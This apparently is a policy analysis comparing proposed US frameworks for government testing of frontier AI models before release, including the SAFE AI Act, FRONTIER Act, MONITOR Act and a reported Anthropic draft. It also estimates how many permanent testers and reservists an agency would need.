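Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and are still writing the text. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill would also impose civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules, according to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

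The bill also lets the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve, and evaluators inside the company would be useful for this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*, 2026). Government evaluators would have the same daily contact with developers' staff as private ones, but would depend on the government for their pay. The agency could also move them to another company every year or two, although they would lose some of what they had learned about the first.

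Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. The agency would need some of that time anyway to recruit evaluators and get them security clearances. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so the Secretary might have to use it before any evaluators were in place to advise.

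The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could examine the developer's records and systems and question its staff. It would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have a report softened before the government sees it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

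Much of the verifier's work would be the kind of governance audit that Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms. But the verifier would also judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, and defines a catastrophic incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A laboratory can estimate how likely such an incident is, but it has no special claim to decide how much of that risk a model's benefits justify, because that is a political question.

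The government would still need its own experts to license the verifiers. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of a verifier's testing plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Expert panels could advise on both decisions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. Yet the new official would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

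Verifiers might not start work any sooner than the SAFE AI Act's evaluators. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the duty to hire a verifier would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, even if the first licence followed immediately. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

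A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and officials would then have to work out which ones mattered.

Trahan outlined a revised version in November that would keep stricter state laws in force, but no text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

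Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

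A staff shortage delays releases if the law makes developers wait for approval, but it lets untested models reach the public if developers may go ahead unless the agency objects. Even a strict approval rule can become a formality if officials approve everything to clear a backlog. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, warns that a release requirement has force only if the testing centre has enough staff to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private market from nothing.

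Anthropic has reportedly drafted a bill under which a court, rather than an official, would decide whether to suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a Commerce official, but would probably know less about AI and might take longer. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June.

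### Three other models

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay its testers more than the civil service does. The testers would work for the industry as a whole, so no single developer could dismiss them.

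FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can upset any one of them without much risk. An AI body might have six large members, each paying about a sixth of its budget. Congress would have to fix the fees by law so that a developer couldn't withhold them after a bad report. The Constitution would also restrict what the body could do on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with power to ban a model would probably face the same objection.

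Federally funded research centres are usually run by universities, non-profits or companies under long-term agreements with the government. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is one example. Staff at these centres are private employees, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them. The centres accept strict limits on outside work in return for access to sensitive information. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this model for AI. A 2025 Senate bill took a related approach. It would make testing compulsory and put the Energy Department, which sponsors Livermore, in charge of it (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

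A research centre would get nearly all its income from the government, which would protect it from developers but not from a White House that dislikes its results. Fees from developers could provide a separate source of money. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charging AI companies for federal charters and using the fees to fund an authority that manages government testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

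A reserve is a group of experts whom the government has vetted, trained and put under contract in advance, and can call up in a crisis. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies, with standing agreements so that they can be appointed quickly. The EU has a similar reserve of private cybersecurity firms for major attacks. If no crisis comes, the EU can use the services it has booked to help organisations prepare for one.

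Reservists without a conflict of interest are hard to find. Most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Recusal would exclude them from most tests, so the government would have to rely mainly on universities, security firms, independent laboratories and its own former testers.

| Design | Who tests? | Who decides? | Who pays the testers? |
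|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Probably the federal budget |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | The developer that hires the verifier |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A Commerce Department regulator | Probably the developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer, whatever the result |
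| Body like FINRA | The body's own staff | The body, under a public agency that can overrule it | All developers, through fees |
| Federally funded research centre | The centre's private employees | A federal agency | The federal budget |
| Crisis reserve | Experts on call, working with officials | The agency that calls them up | The government, for training and call-ups |

### How many testers would a government need?

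An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how a permanent staff and a reserve could fit together. Suppose that six developers each release four models a year. The government tests every model in three risk areas, such as biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each test takes twelve people three weeks. Twelve is on the high side, since Stein and colleagues expect a single threat to need up to a dozen people. The yearly work is

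6 × 4 × 3 × 12 × 3 = 2,592 person-weeks

If each person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness, this takes 2,592 ÷ 44, or about 59 full-time testers. At the earlier figure of $200,000 per employee, they would cost $11.8 million a year, more than the total Congress gave the American centre in 2026.

Fifty-nine testers are enough only if releases are evenly spaced. Three teams of twelve test each release at the same time, so each release occupies 36 people for three weeks. If all six developers release a model in the same week, the government needs 216 testers at once. A staff of 59 would take about eleven weeks to finish, even if nobody took leave. The American review system gives the government up to 30 days with a model, so most of the tests would come too late.

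Smaller overlaps would be common. With 24 releases at random times during the year, three or more would be in testing at once about a sixth of the time. In practice, releases may cluster more than that, because developers may hurry to answer a competitor's new model.

A government could therefore keep enough permanent staff to test two models at once. That means 72 people at work in any week, or about 85 on the payroll to allow for absences. In the worst case, with all six models in testing, it would need another 144 people from the reserve. Each of the 18 teams could then have four permanent testers and eight reservists. The permanent testers could lead the team, handle the most sensitive material and write the conclusions. The reservists could run experiments and grade answers.

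The reserve would be much cheaper than permanent staff. If each reservist spent two paid weeks a year on training, all 144 would cost about $1.3 million a year at the same rate of pay, plus their pay when the government called them up. Having 144 more permanent testers at work every week would take about 170 employees and cost $34 million a year. Most of them would have no model to test for much of the year, though they could spend that time developing better tests.

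The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **More risk areas.** The EU's tender for technical help covers five kinds of risk. Testing five areas instead of three would raise the average need from 59 testers to 98.
- **Internal models.** The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that developers use only internally. If that doubled the number of tests, it would double the average need to 118.
- **Slower tests.** If the biology test were a laboratory trial lasting eight weeks, the average need would be about 92.
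- **Better software.** If AI tools let six people do the work of twelve, about 30 testers would be enough.

These figures leave out lawyers, managers and the people who design new tests. If technical staff made up 80% of the agency, the middle of the range for aviation and medical devices, 85 testers would mean a total staff of about 106. This is near the bottom of Stein and colleagues' range, partly because they also count other kinds of audit.

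The example also shows why many countries can't do this alone. South Korea's six technical evaluators would make up half of one team. Britain's AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could provide the permanent testers but would still need help if all six developers released models at the same time.

### What a mixed arrangement needs

Above all, the agency's own staff must be skilled enough to check outsiders' work. Otherwise its officials will sign orders based on advice they can't assess, as the lawyer did in the biology case.

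An agency needs fewer people to check outsiders' tests than to do all the tests itself, but it needs just as many kinds of expertise. If private verifiers did all 72 tests in the example and officials repeated a fifth of them, the share in the Gujarat experiment, the repeats would take about 518 person-weeks, or 12 full-time testers. Three risk areas would then have four testers each, and a biologist can't stand in for someone who tests cyberattacks. If two of the four biologists left, the agency might be unable to check any biology test properly. It therefore needs enough people in every field to keep working after a few resignations, however small a share of the tests it repeats.

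Officials also have to run some complete tests themselves, because people lose technical skills if they use them only to review reports. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by doing audits. The tests that need the deepest access are a sensible choice for this, since they involve the most sensitive information and have the fewest standard methods.

The agency should choose and pay the outsiders, and keep their test software and raw results. Another team can then continue the work if a contractor goes bankrupt or starts working for a developer. Keeping the software matters most for tests the agency will want to repeat on later models, because it can't compare the results if only a former contractor has the original test.

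A reserve has to be prepared in advance, because security clearance and selling shares in a private company can each take months. The agency could have reservists complete both steps when they join, then test an older model every year alongside the permanent staff. The yearly test would also show which reservists can leave their usual jobs at short notice. Some experts may be on several reserve lists. A virologist on the British, American and European lists, for example, could be called by all three in the same week.

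The division of work can change as methods improve. In aviation, healthcare and several other fields that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies first learned from direct access to companies, then wrote more standardized rules and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would instead start with private verifiers, while the methods are still unsettled. Supporters can reply that private laboratories already have skills that a new agency would need years to acquire. An agency could use those skills without depending on them by running each new kind of test jointly with a laboratory, and licensing private firms to run it alone only after the agency's own staff had mastered it.

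### The case against mixing

When several organisations share the work, each can blame another for a failure. Suppose a subcontractor runs a biology test badly, a verifier includes the result in its report, and an official accepts the report. The developer then releases the model, and someone uses it to make a dangerous virus. The official can say they relied on the verifier, the verifier can say it relied on the subcontractor, and the developer can say it passed its assessment.

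The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by making the verifier fully responsible for its subcontractors' work. But according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, licensed verifiers would also get broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess. If so, the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence. A law could also make one named official responsible for each decision, but this is fair only if that official can demand more tests and delay the release until they are finished.

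The SAFE AI Act would make responsibility clearer, because a single department would set the standards, run the tests and make the decisions. It would also leave fewer people outside the department who could notice a mistake. Dividing these tasks between groups can blur responsibility, but it can also let the groups check one another's work.

The permanent staff may also shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. Suppose outsiders do the most interesting tests while officials manage contracts, and ambitious testers leave for the testing firms, which probably also pay more. The agency then hands over more work because it has fewer people, and its remaining jobs become less attractive. If an agency with 85 testers lost a fifth of them every year and replaced only half of those who left, it would have about 56 after four years, fewer than the 59 it needs for an average year. Managers might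 not notice, because outsiders would still deliver their reports on time. Setting a legal minimum number of technical staff in each risk area would make the decline visible, as would publishing how many tests officials ran themselves.

Someone who finds these dangers too great could argue for using only officials, even at the busiest times. Keeping 216 testers at work every week would take about 255 employees and cost $51 million a year. That is about half the $100 million a year that a draft House bill from June 2026 would have authorised for the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the government would have to find 255 specialists willing to take the jobs, and in an average week fewer than a quarter of those at work would have a new model to test.
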